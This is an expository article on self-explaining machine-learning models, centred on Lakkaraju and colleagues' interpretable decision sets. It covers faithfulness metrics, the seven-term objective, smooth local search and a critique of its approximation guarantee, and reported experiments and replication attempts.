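# Interpretable decision sets and other self-explaining models

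## What a self-explaining model is, and what makes an explanation faithful

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model that gives a reason with each prediction and learns to do both together. More commonly, a model is trained only for accuracy, and a second method is then used to try to work out why it made its decisions. The two kinds of explanation can look much alike, but a medical example shows how they differ.

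A computer program flags a 62-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness for lung cancer. The program may be a short set of if-then rules, including "if the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or older, then lung cancer". Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) learned this rule from medical records in *Interpretable Decision Sets*. A doctor who asks for the reason can be shown the rule that produced the diagnosis. If the program is instead a neural network with millions of parameters, it may give the same diagnosis, but nobody can read a reason off the parameters. A second program therefore makes small changes to the patient's record and measures how the network's output changes. It then lists smoking and age as evidence for the diagnosis and normal blood pressure as evidence against it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate their method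 with a similar list for a flu patient, in which sneezing and headache support the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare the list with her medical knowledge, but it is an estimate of what the network did and may be inaccurate.

Both programs are classifiers, which assign each case one of a fixed set of labels based on features such as age or blood pressure. A learning algorithm fits a classifier to training data, which are cases with known labels. Researchers then measure the classifier's accuracy on test data that the algorithm has not used. A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, usually to a black box. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, runs the black box on many altered copies of a case and fits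 a simple weighted sum of features to the outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction. This value is the average change in output when the feature is added to the possible combinations of the other features.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms for models that provide their own explanations. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) calls an approach self-explaining if the model generates the explanation at the same time as the prediction, using information produced in making that prediction. Rules, decision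 trees and networks that put weights on parts of their input all meet this definition. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish global interpretability, which is knowledge of the patterns a model follows in general, from local interpretability, which is knowledge of the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a particular loan application failed. A set of rules offers both kinds, while a network that highlights a few words offers only local interpretability.

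There is no agreed test for whether a model is self-explaining. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, complain that claims of inherent explainability still rest on "we know it when we see it", a standard no regulator can audit. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, reserve "self-explaining" for models that output an explanation alongside the answer, and call models with a readable architecture "intrinsic". The two terms reflect a real difference in how firmly the explanation is tied to the prediction.

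### Three ties between explanation and prediction

An explanation is most firmly tied to a model when it is the model itself. This is true of the lung cancer rule and of the decision set it belongs to, an unordered collection of if-then rules that each make sense without the others. When a single rule covers a case, the stated reason matches the computation because applying the rule is the computation. Post-hoc methods cannot match this, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a completely faithful explanation is often impossible unless it is the complete description of the model.

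A model that serves as its own explanation is not necessarily easy to understand. A weighted sum over thousands of features is a complete description of itself, but no reader can take it in. The parts of a readable model do not always explain the whole, either. Merry and colleagues give the example of a risk model in which one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still does not know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks, so a full explanation must also cover how they are combined. Decision sets have a similar problem when no rule applies to a case, or when several do. A default label or a tie-breaking procedure then determines the prediction, which happened for 14% to 22% of cases in the datasets that Lakkaraju and colleagues used. A model can also be "inherently explainable but wrong", as Merry and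 colleagues put it, because a rule can describe the model perfectly and still be false about lung cancer.

Three kinds of self-explaining model have a looser link between explanation and prediction. They first produce the explanation and then compute the prediction from it alone.

- A selector picks some of the input, say two sentences of a long review, and a predictor labels the review from those two sentences.
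- A concept bottleneck model turns an X-ray into scores for quantities with human names, such as the narrowness of a joint, and predicts from the scores.
- A prototype model compares a case with typical examples that it learned in training and predicts from the similarities.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of language-model interpretability, calls the arrangement "explain-then-predict" when the explanation is text. The arrangement guarantees that the predictor did not directly receive anything the explanation left out. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that cite evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) regard models that select text in this way as faithful by construction, because we know which snippets the predictor used.

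That guarantee covers only one stage of the model. The earlier stage, which chose the sentences or scored the concepts, is usually an ordinary black box. It has access to the whole input, so it can determine the answer itself. For example, a selector might pick a comma from every review it has classed as positive and a full stop from every negative one. The predictor would then be right every time, but the explanation would be only a punctuation mark. Madsen and colleagues report that jointly trained explainers often learn to encode the prediction like this, which makes the explainer part of the black box. Concept scores can carry hidden information in a similar way.

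In the loosest arrangement, the explanation is just another output of the same model. A language model, a network trained to produce text, answers a question and also writes a paragraph of reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes models that predict first and then write an explanation conditioned on the question and answer from models that produce the answer and explanation within a shared framework. Neither architecture forces the stated reasons to match the computation. About all we can say in advance is that the same parameters generate both, so the model could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer. Training does little to encourage this, because the model learns from explanations written by people who could not see its workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a language model to explain itself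 may change the decision it was supposed to explain, which makes the explanation harder to check.

In chain-of-thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* groups it with "predict-and-explain" methods, despite its resemblance to models that predict from their explanations, because the final answer depends on the question as well as on the written steps. The model can therefore answer directly from the question without using the steps, which a predictor that receives only two sentences cannot do.

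### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on human-written reasons tends to produce plausible explanations, but they may not be faithful. If a model diagnosed illness from the patient's ID number, a faithful explanation would seem absurd to any doctor, and it would be very useful because it would reveal the model's flaw.

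Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it leads her to trust the model without good reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to rate explanations for faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also advise against judging explanations by correct answers that people supply, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer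 is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg hold self-explaining models to the same standard. Rudin and others prefer such models to post-hoc explanation because they consider the models' explanations more faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody still has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network forms a weighted average of its internal representations. The weights seem to show which words mattered, but each representation may already mix information from many words by the time the network weights it, as Madsen and colleagues point out. A large weight at the position of "superb" therefore need not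 mean that "superb" mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation that approximates the model loses information, so it must differ from the model on some inputs, which a patient critic will find. They therefore propose judging how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, and on particular kinds of input. Their argument applies to any explanation shorter than the model, but not to rules that are themselves the whole model. This makes rules the natural standard for judging other self-explaining models.

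### Sufficiency, necessity and simulatability

Since no one can compare an explanation with the model's reasoning directly, researchers test for consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have. Suppose that a classifier gives the review "Slow in places, but superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive and cites the word "superb". The test of sufficiency keeps only the cited evidence. If the classifier gives "superb" alone a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.02 and the evidence is close to sufficient. The test of necessity removes the cited evidence. If "Slow in places, but" gets 0.30, the fall of 0.60 indicates that the classifier needed the word. DeYoung and colleagues, who call the second measure comprehensiveness, write the two as follows, where *m* is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, *x* the input and *r* the cited part:

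sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

A faithful citation should score low on the first measure and high on the second, but a citation can do well on one and badly on the other. In "superb and deeply moving", the word "superb" may be sufficient for the prediction yet unnecessary, because the rest of the sentence would have led to the same prediction without it. Work on rules and logic often uses a stricter notion of sufficiency, under which the cited feature values must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take.

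The benchmark's results show that an explanation can be more plausible to people but less faithful on one of these tests. On film reviews, attention weights, which are built into the model, agreed better than LIME's scores with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for words ranked at random.

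Removing words from a review is a flawed way to test whether they mattered to the classifier. The gaps make the review unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's confidence may fall even if the missing words didn't matter. One remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model that trains by filling in masked words and so learns to represent "no information at this position".

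Simulatability measures how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. It suits explanations of any form, including written ones that cite no particular part of the input. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease in only one of two patients whose records differ only in age. An explanation of that diagnosis that emphasizes chest pain and omits age would lead the observer to expect the same diagnosis for both. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and scores explanations by the share of avoidable errors they remove. If observers predict the model correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of a possible 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 0.30. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled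 observers.

The idea goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed a forward test, in which people work out the output from an input and an explanation, and a counterfactual test, in which they say what would have to change for the output to change. Using people as observers does not break the rule against human judgement, as long as they predict the model's behaviour and do not grade the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students with a background in computing or statistics. They kept the explained cases apart from the test cases, because some explanations contain the answer, and they balanced the model's right and wrong predictions so that nobody could do well by guessing the true label. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped in the counterfactual test.

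The choice of new inputs also matters. Mayne and colleagues describe a case in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and concludes that the hummingbird is heavier. The observer must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be perfectly faithful and still not help, because the answer depends on what the model has stored about the weight of a dollar bill.

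## How an interpretable decision set is defined and learned

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed interpretable decision sets as an alternative to decision lists. A decision list is an ordered chain of if, else-if rules, in which each rule applies only when all the earlier ones fail. The list they show for the medical records begins with these rules:

1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or older, then lung cancer.
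2. Else if the patient is at risk of depression, then depression.
3. Else if the patient has a body mass index of at least 0.2 (on the dataset's own scale) and is 60 or older, then diabetes.

Rule 3 mentions only weight and age, but it applies only to patients whom rules 1 and 2 have missed. These are patients who do not meet all the requirements for lung cancer, are not at risk of depression, have a body mass index of at least 0.2 and are 60 or older. A reader has to keep track of six requirements instead of two, and the number grows with every further rule. Classes that first appear late in the list are the hardest to understand, because the list describes them only as what is left after the other classes.

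Clark and Boswell, in *Rule Induction with CN2*, made the same complaint in 1991. Their example is a list that begins "if it has feathers, it is a bird" and continues "else if it has two legs, it is a human". The second rule is false on its own, since birds also have two legs. Their program, CN2, originally learned lists, and they changed it to learn unordered rules. For each class, the new version searches for a good rule, then removes the examples of that class that the rule covers so that it does not find the same rule again. It keeps all the examples of the other classes, because each unordered rule has to distinguish its class from the others without relying on earlier rules. The unordered sets were about twice as large as the lists. CN2 also built its sets one rule at a time and did not penalize rules for covering the same cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead score whole sets of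 rules, with a penalty for overlap, and search for a set with a high score.

Even without an order, a decision set can draw any boundary between classes that a decision list or a decision tree can draw, but its rules must include the negations that a list leaves implicit. For example, rule 1 does not apply to a patient of 60 or older who either has no respiratory illness or does not smoke. The rules of a decision set join their requirements only with "and", so a set needs two rules to replace rule 3, one for each of these cases.

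### Rules, cover and overlap

A predicate is a single requirement, such as "age ≥ 50". One or more predicates joined by "and" form a condition, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call an itemset. A rule pairs a condition with a class, and a decision set is any collection of such rules. An example with ten invented patients illustrates the other definitions.

| Patient | Smoker | 50 or older | Allergy | Diagnosis |
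|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | lung cancer |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | lung cancer |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | lung cancer |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | asthma |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | asthma |
| 6 | yes | no | no | asthma |
| 7 | no | yes | no | lung cancer |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | asthma |
| 9 | no | no | yes | asthma |
| 10 | no | no | yes | asthma |

Set A has two rules:

- If the patient smokes and is 50 or older, then lung cancer.
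- If the patient does not smoke, then asthma.

Set B has three:

- If the patient smokes, then lung cancer.
- If the patient is 50 or older, then lung cancer.
- If the patient has an allergy, then asthma.

The cover of a rule is the set of data points that satisfy its condition, whatever their true class. The smoking rule in Set B covers patients 1 to 6. Its correct cover is the set of covered patients who belong to the predicted class (1, 2 and 3), and its incorrect cover is the rest (4, 5 and 6). The overlap of two rules is the set of points that both cover. The smoking rule and the age rule overlap on patients 1 to 4, but they predict the same class, so the overlap doesn't harm the prediction. The smoking rule also overlaps with the allergy rule on patients 4 and 5, where their predictions conflict. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues still use these definitions in *Learning High Coverage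 Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) and call them standard.

A case that satisfies exactly one rule gets that rule's class. The user chooses a default class for cases that no rule covers and a tie-breaking function for cases that several rules cover. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the most common class in the training data as the default and broke ties in favour of the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a rule's precision (the share of the cases it covers that it classifies correctly) and its recall (the share of its class that it covers).

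In Set B, the F1 scores are 0.60 for the smoking rule, 0.80 for the age rule and 0.91 for the allergy rule. Patient 4 satisfies all three rules, and the allergy rule has the highest score, so Set B correctly predicts asthma. A majority vote among the rules, another option that Lakkaraju and colleagues mention, would have predicted lung cancer. With the F1 tie-break, Set B classifies nine of the ten patients correctly, all except patient 6. Set A has no conflicts, but patients 5 and 6 satisfy neither of its rules and get the default label, asthma. Set A classifies eight patients correctly.

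### From frequent conditions to candidate rules

Learning a decision set takes two stages. The first produces a pool of candidate rules, and the second chooses some of them.

The first stage uses Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations of values that often occur together. Lakkaraju and colleagues set the threshold, called the support, at 1% of the dataset, or 1,508 patients in their 150,743 medical records. A combination cannot be more common than any of its parts, so if fewer than 1% of patients have a symptom, the algorithm can skip every combination that includes it. A condition that held for only 1,000 patients would never become a candidate, even if all of them had leukaemia.

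The method then pairs each surviving condition with each class, as described in *PyIDS* (Filip and Kliegr, 2019), which presents a faster reimplementation. With six diagnoses, the condition "smokes" yields six candidate rules, most of them poor. Earlier rule learners such as CBA, which also starts from frequent conditions, kept only rules that were right often enough on the training data. Decision set learning assesses accuracy only in the second stage, so it has more rules to choose from but the search is slower.

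Frequency is a questionable way to choose candidate conditions. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, object that a frequent condition may not help distinguish the classes and may simply combine common but unrelated values. The second stage can reject such a condition, but it cannot recover a useful one that Apriori left out.

### The seven terms of the objective

The second stage gives every possible decision set a score and looks for a set with a high score. Let *N* be the number of data points, *M* the number of candidate conditions and *L* the number of predicates in the longest condition. The score is the sum of seven terms.

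| Term | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | *M* − number of rules | few rules |
| *f*₂ | *L* × *M* − total number of predicates in the rules | short rules |
| *f*₃ | *N* × *M*² − total overlap between rules of the same class | little repetition within a class |
| *f*₄ | *N* × *M*² − total overlap between rules of different classes | few conflicts |
| *f*₅ | number of classes that at least one rule predicts | a rule for every class, including rare ones |
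| *f*₆ | *N* × *M* − total size of the rules' incorrect covers | precision |
| *f*₇ | number of points that at least one rule covers correctly | recall |

The learner maximizes the weighted sum λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂ + … + λ₇*f*₇, where the weights λ are zero or positive. The large constants in five of the formulas turn penalties into rewards. For example, a set with no overlaps scores the full *N* × *M*², and each overlapping point subtracts one.

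Suppose the candidate conditions for the ten patients are the five that Sets A and B use. Then *N* is 10, *M* is 5 and *L* is 2. The table below shows the scores with every weight equal to 1. The last column is for an empty set, which has no rules and gives everyone the default label.

| Term | Set A | Set B | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁, number of rules | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| *f*₂, rule length | 7 | 7 | 10 |
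| *f*₃, overlap within classes | 250 | 246 | 250 |
| *f*₄, overlap between classes | 250 | 246 | 250 |
| *f*₅, class coverage | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *f*₆, precision | 48 | 45 | 50 |
| *f*₇, recall | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 566 | 557 | 565 |

Set A scores highest, although Set B classifies one more patient correctly. Set B loses eight points for overlap and three more points than Set A for incorrect cover, and its better recall doesn't make up for these losses. The empty set also scores higher than Set B, even though it classifies only six patients correctly.

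These totals count only the overlap between distinct rules. The printed formulas also include each rule's overlap with itself, which is its cover. Read literally, with equal weights, they would always make the empty set best. A new rule would lose one point in *f*₃ for each patient it covers and could gain at most that many in *f*₇. It could gain one point for a new class, but it would lose at least two for increasing the number of rules and their total length.

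The ranking of the sets depends heavily on the weights. If the recall weight rises from 1 to 5, Set B overtakes Set A by 593 to 590. Filip and Kliegr point out that weights are hard to choose by hand because the terms have very different scales. One extra rule lowers *f*₁ by a single point, while two broad rules that cover the same half of a large dataset can lower *f*₃ or *f*₄ by tens of thousands, so giving one property twice the weight of another does not mean that the user cares about it twice as much. Antony and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing limits on accuracy, rule length, number of rules and overlap, and then maximizing the share of cases that the rules cover.

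### Why the best set is hard to find

With 100 conditions and two classes, there are 200 candidate rules and 2²⁰⁰ possible sets, a number with 61 digits. No computer can score them all, and Lakkaraju and colleagues note that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in manageable time as the problem grows. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

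Finding the best decision set is at least as hard as the set cover problem, a classic NP-hard problem. Suppose that all the data points belong to one class, recall has a weight of 1, the number of rules has a weight of ½, and the other weights are zero. Covering even one more point is then worth an extra rule, so finding the best set means covering every point that can be covered with as few rules as possible, which is the set cover problem.

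The objective does have one helpful property: it is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. In symbols, for any set of rules *A* contained in a larger set *B*, and any rule *x* outside *B*,

*f*(*A* with *x*) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* with *x*) − *f*(*B*).

Adding a rule to a set never raises the score by more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. For example, adding the rule "if 50 or older, then lung cancer" to the empty set raises the score from 565 to 566. Adding it to a set that already contains the smoking rule lowers the score from 564 to 557, because it covers four patients who were already covered and adds only one correct diagnosis.

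Each term either contributes to diminishing returns or leaves them unchanged. A correctly covered patient counts once in *f*₇, however many rules apply, and a class counts once in *f*₅. The overlap penalty for adding a given rule can only grow as the set gets larger, because there are more rules it can overlap with. The penalty for a rule in *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₆ is the same in any set. Sums of submodular functions with non-negative weights are submodular, so the whole objective is too.

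The objective is also non-monotone, meaning that an extra rule can lower the score, and non-normal, meaning that the empty set does not score zero. Both properties make the search harder to analyse.

### How smooth local search adds and removes rules

A simple local search starts with some set of rules and adds or removes one rule at a time as long as the score improves. It can get stuck at a set that no single change improves but that scores far below the best. *Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions* (Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák, 2009) gives a small example in which such a search can stop at a score of 1 although the best score is 3. The paper's smooth local search, which Lakkaraju and colleagues adopt, evaluates each rule by its average effect on the score across many random sets.

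For *n* candidate rules, it works as follows.

1. Start with no rules selected and estimate the best possible score. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the score of a random half of the candidates as the estimate.
2. Draw many random sets, in which each selected rule appears with probability 2/3 and each unselected rule with probability 1/3. For every candidate, compare the average score with the rule forced into these sets and with the rule forced out.
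3. If some unselected rule raises the average by more than 2/*n*² of the estimated best score, select it and go back to step 2. If some selected rule lowers the average by more than that amount, drop it and go back to step 2.
4. When no rule qualifies for either change, produce two sets. One is a fresh random draw with the same probabilities as in step 2. The other contains every rule that the search did not select and none that it did. Return whichever scores higher.

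On average, the random draw leaves out a third of the selected rules and includes a third of the rejected ones, so the output is not the selection itself. The proof needs the set of rejected rules as a possible output, because if the random draw is poor, that set must be good enough to make up for it.

Feige and colleagues prove that, for any non-negative submodular function, the expected score of the result is at least 2/5 of the best possible, minus a small amount that shrinks as the number of candidates grows. With 200 candidates, the guaranteed expected score is about 39% of the best possible. Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on this theorem when they call their rule sets near-optimal, in contrast to sets that earlier methods built one rule at a time.

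### What the 2/5 guarantee is worth

For the decision set objective with equal weights, the guarantee is worth almost nothing. Take 1,000 data points, 100 candidate conditions, a maximum length of three predicates and two classes. An empty decision set has no rules, no predicates, no overlaps and no incorrect cover, so it collects the full constant in five of the seven terms:

100 + 300 + 10,000,000 + 10,000,000 + 100,000 = 20,100,400.

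Only class coverage and recall can raise a set's score above this total, class coverage by at most 2 points and recall by at most 1,000. So no decision set can score more than 20,101,402, and 2/5 of that is about 8.04 million. The empty set, which contains no rules, scores more than 99.99% of the maximum.

The bound also admits sets that are much worse than the empty set. For example, 150 rules that all fire on every one of the 1,000 data points form 11,175 pairs, each with an overlap of 1,000, which lowers the score by about 11.2 million. Even after the largest possible deductions for errors, number of rules and length, the set scores more than 8.7 million and meets the bound, although it is not interpretable.

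The large constants also keep the search from selecting rules. With 200 candidate rules, the threshold in step 3 is 2/40,000 of the best score, or about 1,005 points. A single rule can add at most 1,000 points for recall and one for a new class, and it subtracts at least two, so its net gain can never exceed 999. If the estimates are accurate, the algorithm selects no rules at all and returns either all 200 candidates or a random third of them, about 67 rules. The theorem still holds and the algorithm works as designed, but the score consists almost entirely of constants.

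Tuning the weights changes these figures. The bound excludes the empty set only when recall and class coverage can add more than one and a half times the empty set's score. If the other weights stay at 1, the weight on recall would have to exceed 30,000. Setting the weights on overlap and precision to zero would also exclude it, because the empty set would then score 400 and the maximum would be at most 1,402, but this would remove the overlap penalty that distinguishes the method from CN2. The calculation must be repeated for other weights and datasets, because "at least 2/5 of the optimum" conveys little without it.

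The constants keep every score non-negative, as the theorem requires, but they also make its guarantee uninformative. Subtracting them would give the empty set a score of zero and make the guarantee measure real improvement, but many sets would then have negative scores. Feige and colleagues explain that the restriction to non-negative functions is unavoidable in general, because even deciding whether any set scores above zero is NP-hard for an arbitrary submodular function. In *Curvature Beyond Positivity*, Chen and Kuhnle (2026) prove a guarantee for submodular functions that take negative values, but the guaranteed share of the optimum depends on the function's curvature, a measure of how far the function is from a simple sum.

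The constants are also based on the mistaken assumption that a decision set has at most as many rules as there are candidate conditions. The search space allows one rule for each condition and class, so the ten-patient example has five conditions but ten candidate rules. A set with all ten would score −5 on *f*₁ and −2 on *f*₂. If only those two terms carried weight, the total would be negative, although Lakkaraju and colleagues state in a theorem that the objective is never negative. Replacing the number of conditions with the number of candidate rules fixes this. But it raises the empty set's score in the 1,000-point example to 80,200,800, while any set can still add at most 1,002.

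Lakkaraju and colleagues call smooth local search the best known method for such functions, but Zhang and Gionis point to a randomized algorithm, published in 2015, that guarantees half of the optimum. *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise* (2025) describes this algorithm, called double greedy. It starts with one empty set and one full set, then goes through the candidates one at a time, either adding each to the first set or removing it from the second, until the two sets are identical. A stronger algorithm like this one would not help much, because the empty decision set also reaches half of the optimum. Feige and colleagues prove that even a set chosen by tossing a coin for each candidate reaches a quarter of the optimum on average. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) cites this result as a reason for caution, since such a guarantee does not show that an algorithm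 is doing anything subtle.

Much of the control over a learned set comes from the choice of weights. Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the data to choose them, adjusting one weight at a time to find the highest AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They accepted only weights that produced a set with at most 15 rules, an average of at most 10 predicates per rule, an average overlap between pairs of rules of at most 10% of the data, at most 15% of cases uncovered and at least one rule for every class. These limits apply directly to the rules that a doctor would read, and an empty set fails them. However, Filip and Kliegr found that repeated runs of smooth local search can return quite different rule sets, which makes it harder to compare choices of weights. Their program and the original code therefore also offer a deterministic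 local search, which has no random draws. Feige and colleagues could guarantee only about a third of the optimum for this kind of search.

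## How decision sets performed, and later ways to learn them

The 2/5 guarantee is too weak to show that a learned decision set is good, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested it on three sets of records. The first covered 86,152 defendants released on bail, and the task was to predict whether each would miss a court date, commit a non-violent crime, commit a violent crime or do none of these. The second covered 21,713 students, and the task was to predict from their records in grades 6 to 8 whether they would graduate on time, graduate late or drop out. The third covered the 150,743 patients whose records produced the lung cancer rule, each with one of six diseases.

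### Accuracy against seven other methods

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision sets with other methods, including the rule learners CN2, CBA and a method for Bayesian decision lists, which favours a small number of short rules. They also included random forests and gradient boosting, which each combined fifty decision trees, making them accurate but hard to read. They tested every method with ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. AUC requires a probability for each case, but a decision set outputs only a class, so they used the precision of the rule that decided the case as its probability.

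| Method | Bail | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
| Random forest | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| CN2 | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| CBA | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
| Single decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Interpretable decision set | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |
| Bayesian decision list | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |

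Lakkaraju and colleagues say in their abstract that decision sets are as accurate as state-of-the-art methods, but the table only partly supports this. Decision sets ranked sixth of eight on every dataset. The gaps on the bail and student data were small, and Lakkaraju and colleagues call those results comparable to those of CN2, CBA and single trees. They acknowledge a slight shortfall on the patient data. It looks larger when measured against chance, which is an AUC of 50. CN2 scored 14.78 points above chance and the decision set scored 11.19, about a quarter less.

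### Shorter rules and what they cost

In return, the decision set was shorter. On the patient data it had 12 rules averaging 3.17 conditions each, or about 38 conditions in all, while CN2 had 38 rules averaging 9.78, or about 372. The gap is partly due to the set-up. Lakkaraju and colleagues capped CN2's rules at ten conditions, and an average of 9.78 means that most of the rules reached the cap. A lower cap would have produced shorter rules, but it is unknown how much accuracy they would have lost.

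The comparison with decision lists is less clear. Lakkaraju and colleagues define the length of a rule in a list as its own conditions plus those of every earlier rule. CBA's list had 32 rules, so even with one condition in each, the average length would be 16.5, but the reported figure is 8.60. The Bayesian list had 11 rules, so its reported average of 8.46 is possible under the definition, but it may have the same problem. A clearer advantage over the Bayesian list is that the decision set had rules for all six diseases, while the list had none for two rare blood cancers.

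Lakkaraju and colleagues also removed parts of the seven-term objective one at a time and learned the patient model again.

| Version | AUC | Number of rules | Average length | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 61.19 | 12 | 3.17 | 0.09 |
| Without the brevity terms | 63.64 | 14 | 6.88 | 0.04 |
| Without the overlap terms | 61.02 | 11 | 3.54 | 0.16 |
| Without the class coverage term | 59.28 | 10 | 3.09 | 0.01 |
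| Without the precision term | 51.26 | 12 | 3.19 | 0.09 |
| Without the recall term | 53.38 | 11 | 3.18 | 0.10 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from favouring few, short rules. Dropping the two terms that do this raised the AUC by 2.45 points, which closes most of the gap to gradient boosting. The resulting set had about 96 conditions, a quarter as many as CN2's, and scored about one point lower. Limiting overlap between rules seems not to have reduced accuracy, because the AUC barely changed without the overlap terms. A user who can tolerate seven conditions per rule could therefore have had a noticeably better model while still limiting overlap, which distinguishes the method from CN2.

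### What readers could do with the rules

To test whether shorter, separate rules help people, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford and showed each one a single model of the patient data, either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions and wrote two descriptions of the patients with a given disease. A typical true-or-false question was whether a respiratory illness and smoking are enough to be sure that a patient has lung cancer. The answer is no, because the rule also requires the patient to be 50 or older.

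| Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The students' mistakes fit the argument against lists. Students who saw a list often described a rule as if the earlier rules did not exist, or defined one disease by the absence of another, as in "not diagnosed with lung cancer, so probably depression". Students who saw a decision set mostly erred by leaving out a rule or a condition, though students who saw a list left out rules too.

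The gap in correct descriptions is too large to be due to chance, but the figures for time and length are less reliable because they include only descriptions that both graders marked as correct. If half the students saw each model, the list's figures come from about seven descriptions.

It is also unclear how far the result extends, because the study used one dataset and one rival method, and its participants already knew how if-then-else logic works. The two models differed in their rules as well as their form, since separate algorithms had learned them. A cleaner test would write the same classifier both ways. The tasks also suited decision sets. Describing everyone with depression is laborious with a list, but finding the prediction for one patient is easy, because the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. With a decision set, the reader has to check every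 rule and, if two conflict, know which has the higher F1 score. The study did not test this, and the grading guidelines that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe do not mention ties.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) later gave people decision sets that differed in one kind of complexity at a time. Their paper, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, followed earlier work led by Menaka Narayanan. Readers slowed down most when a set introduced intermediate concepts, for example by defining "high risk" as smoking and being over 50 and then using the term in later rules. Longer sets slowed readers less, and repeating a variable across rules mattered least. The 2016 objective penalizes length, but it has no term for intermediate concepts, which its rules cannot contain.

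### Attempts to run the method again

Filip and Kliegr could not repeat the 2016 experiments because the three datasets are not public. PyIDS, their faster version of the program, stores the cases each rule covers and the overlap between each pair of rules instead of recomputing them at every step. On a dataset of 150 iris flowers, it learned from 35 candidate rules in about four seconds, several orders of magnitude faster than the original code. The memory needed to store the overlaps grows with the square of the number of candidate rules. When Filip and Kliegr tried public datasets about as large as the original three, neither program could handle them. Lakkaraju and colleagues had reported learning from hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

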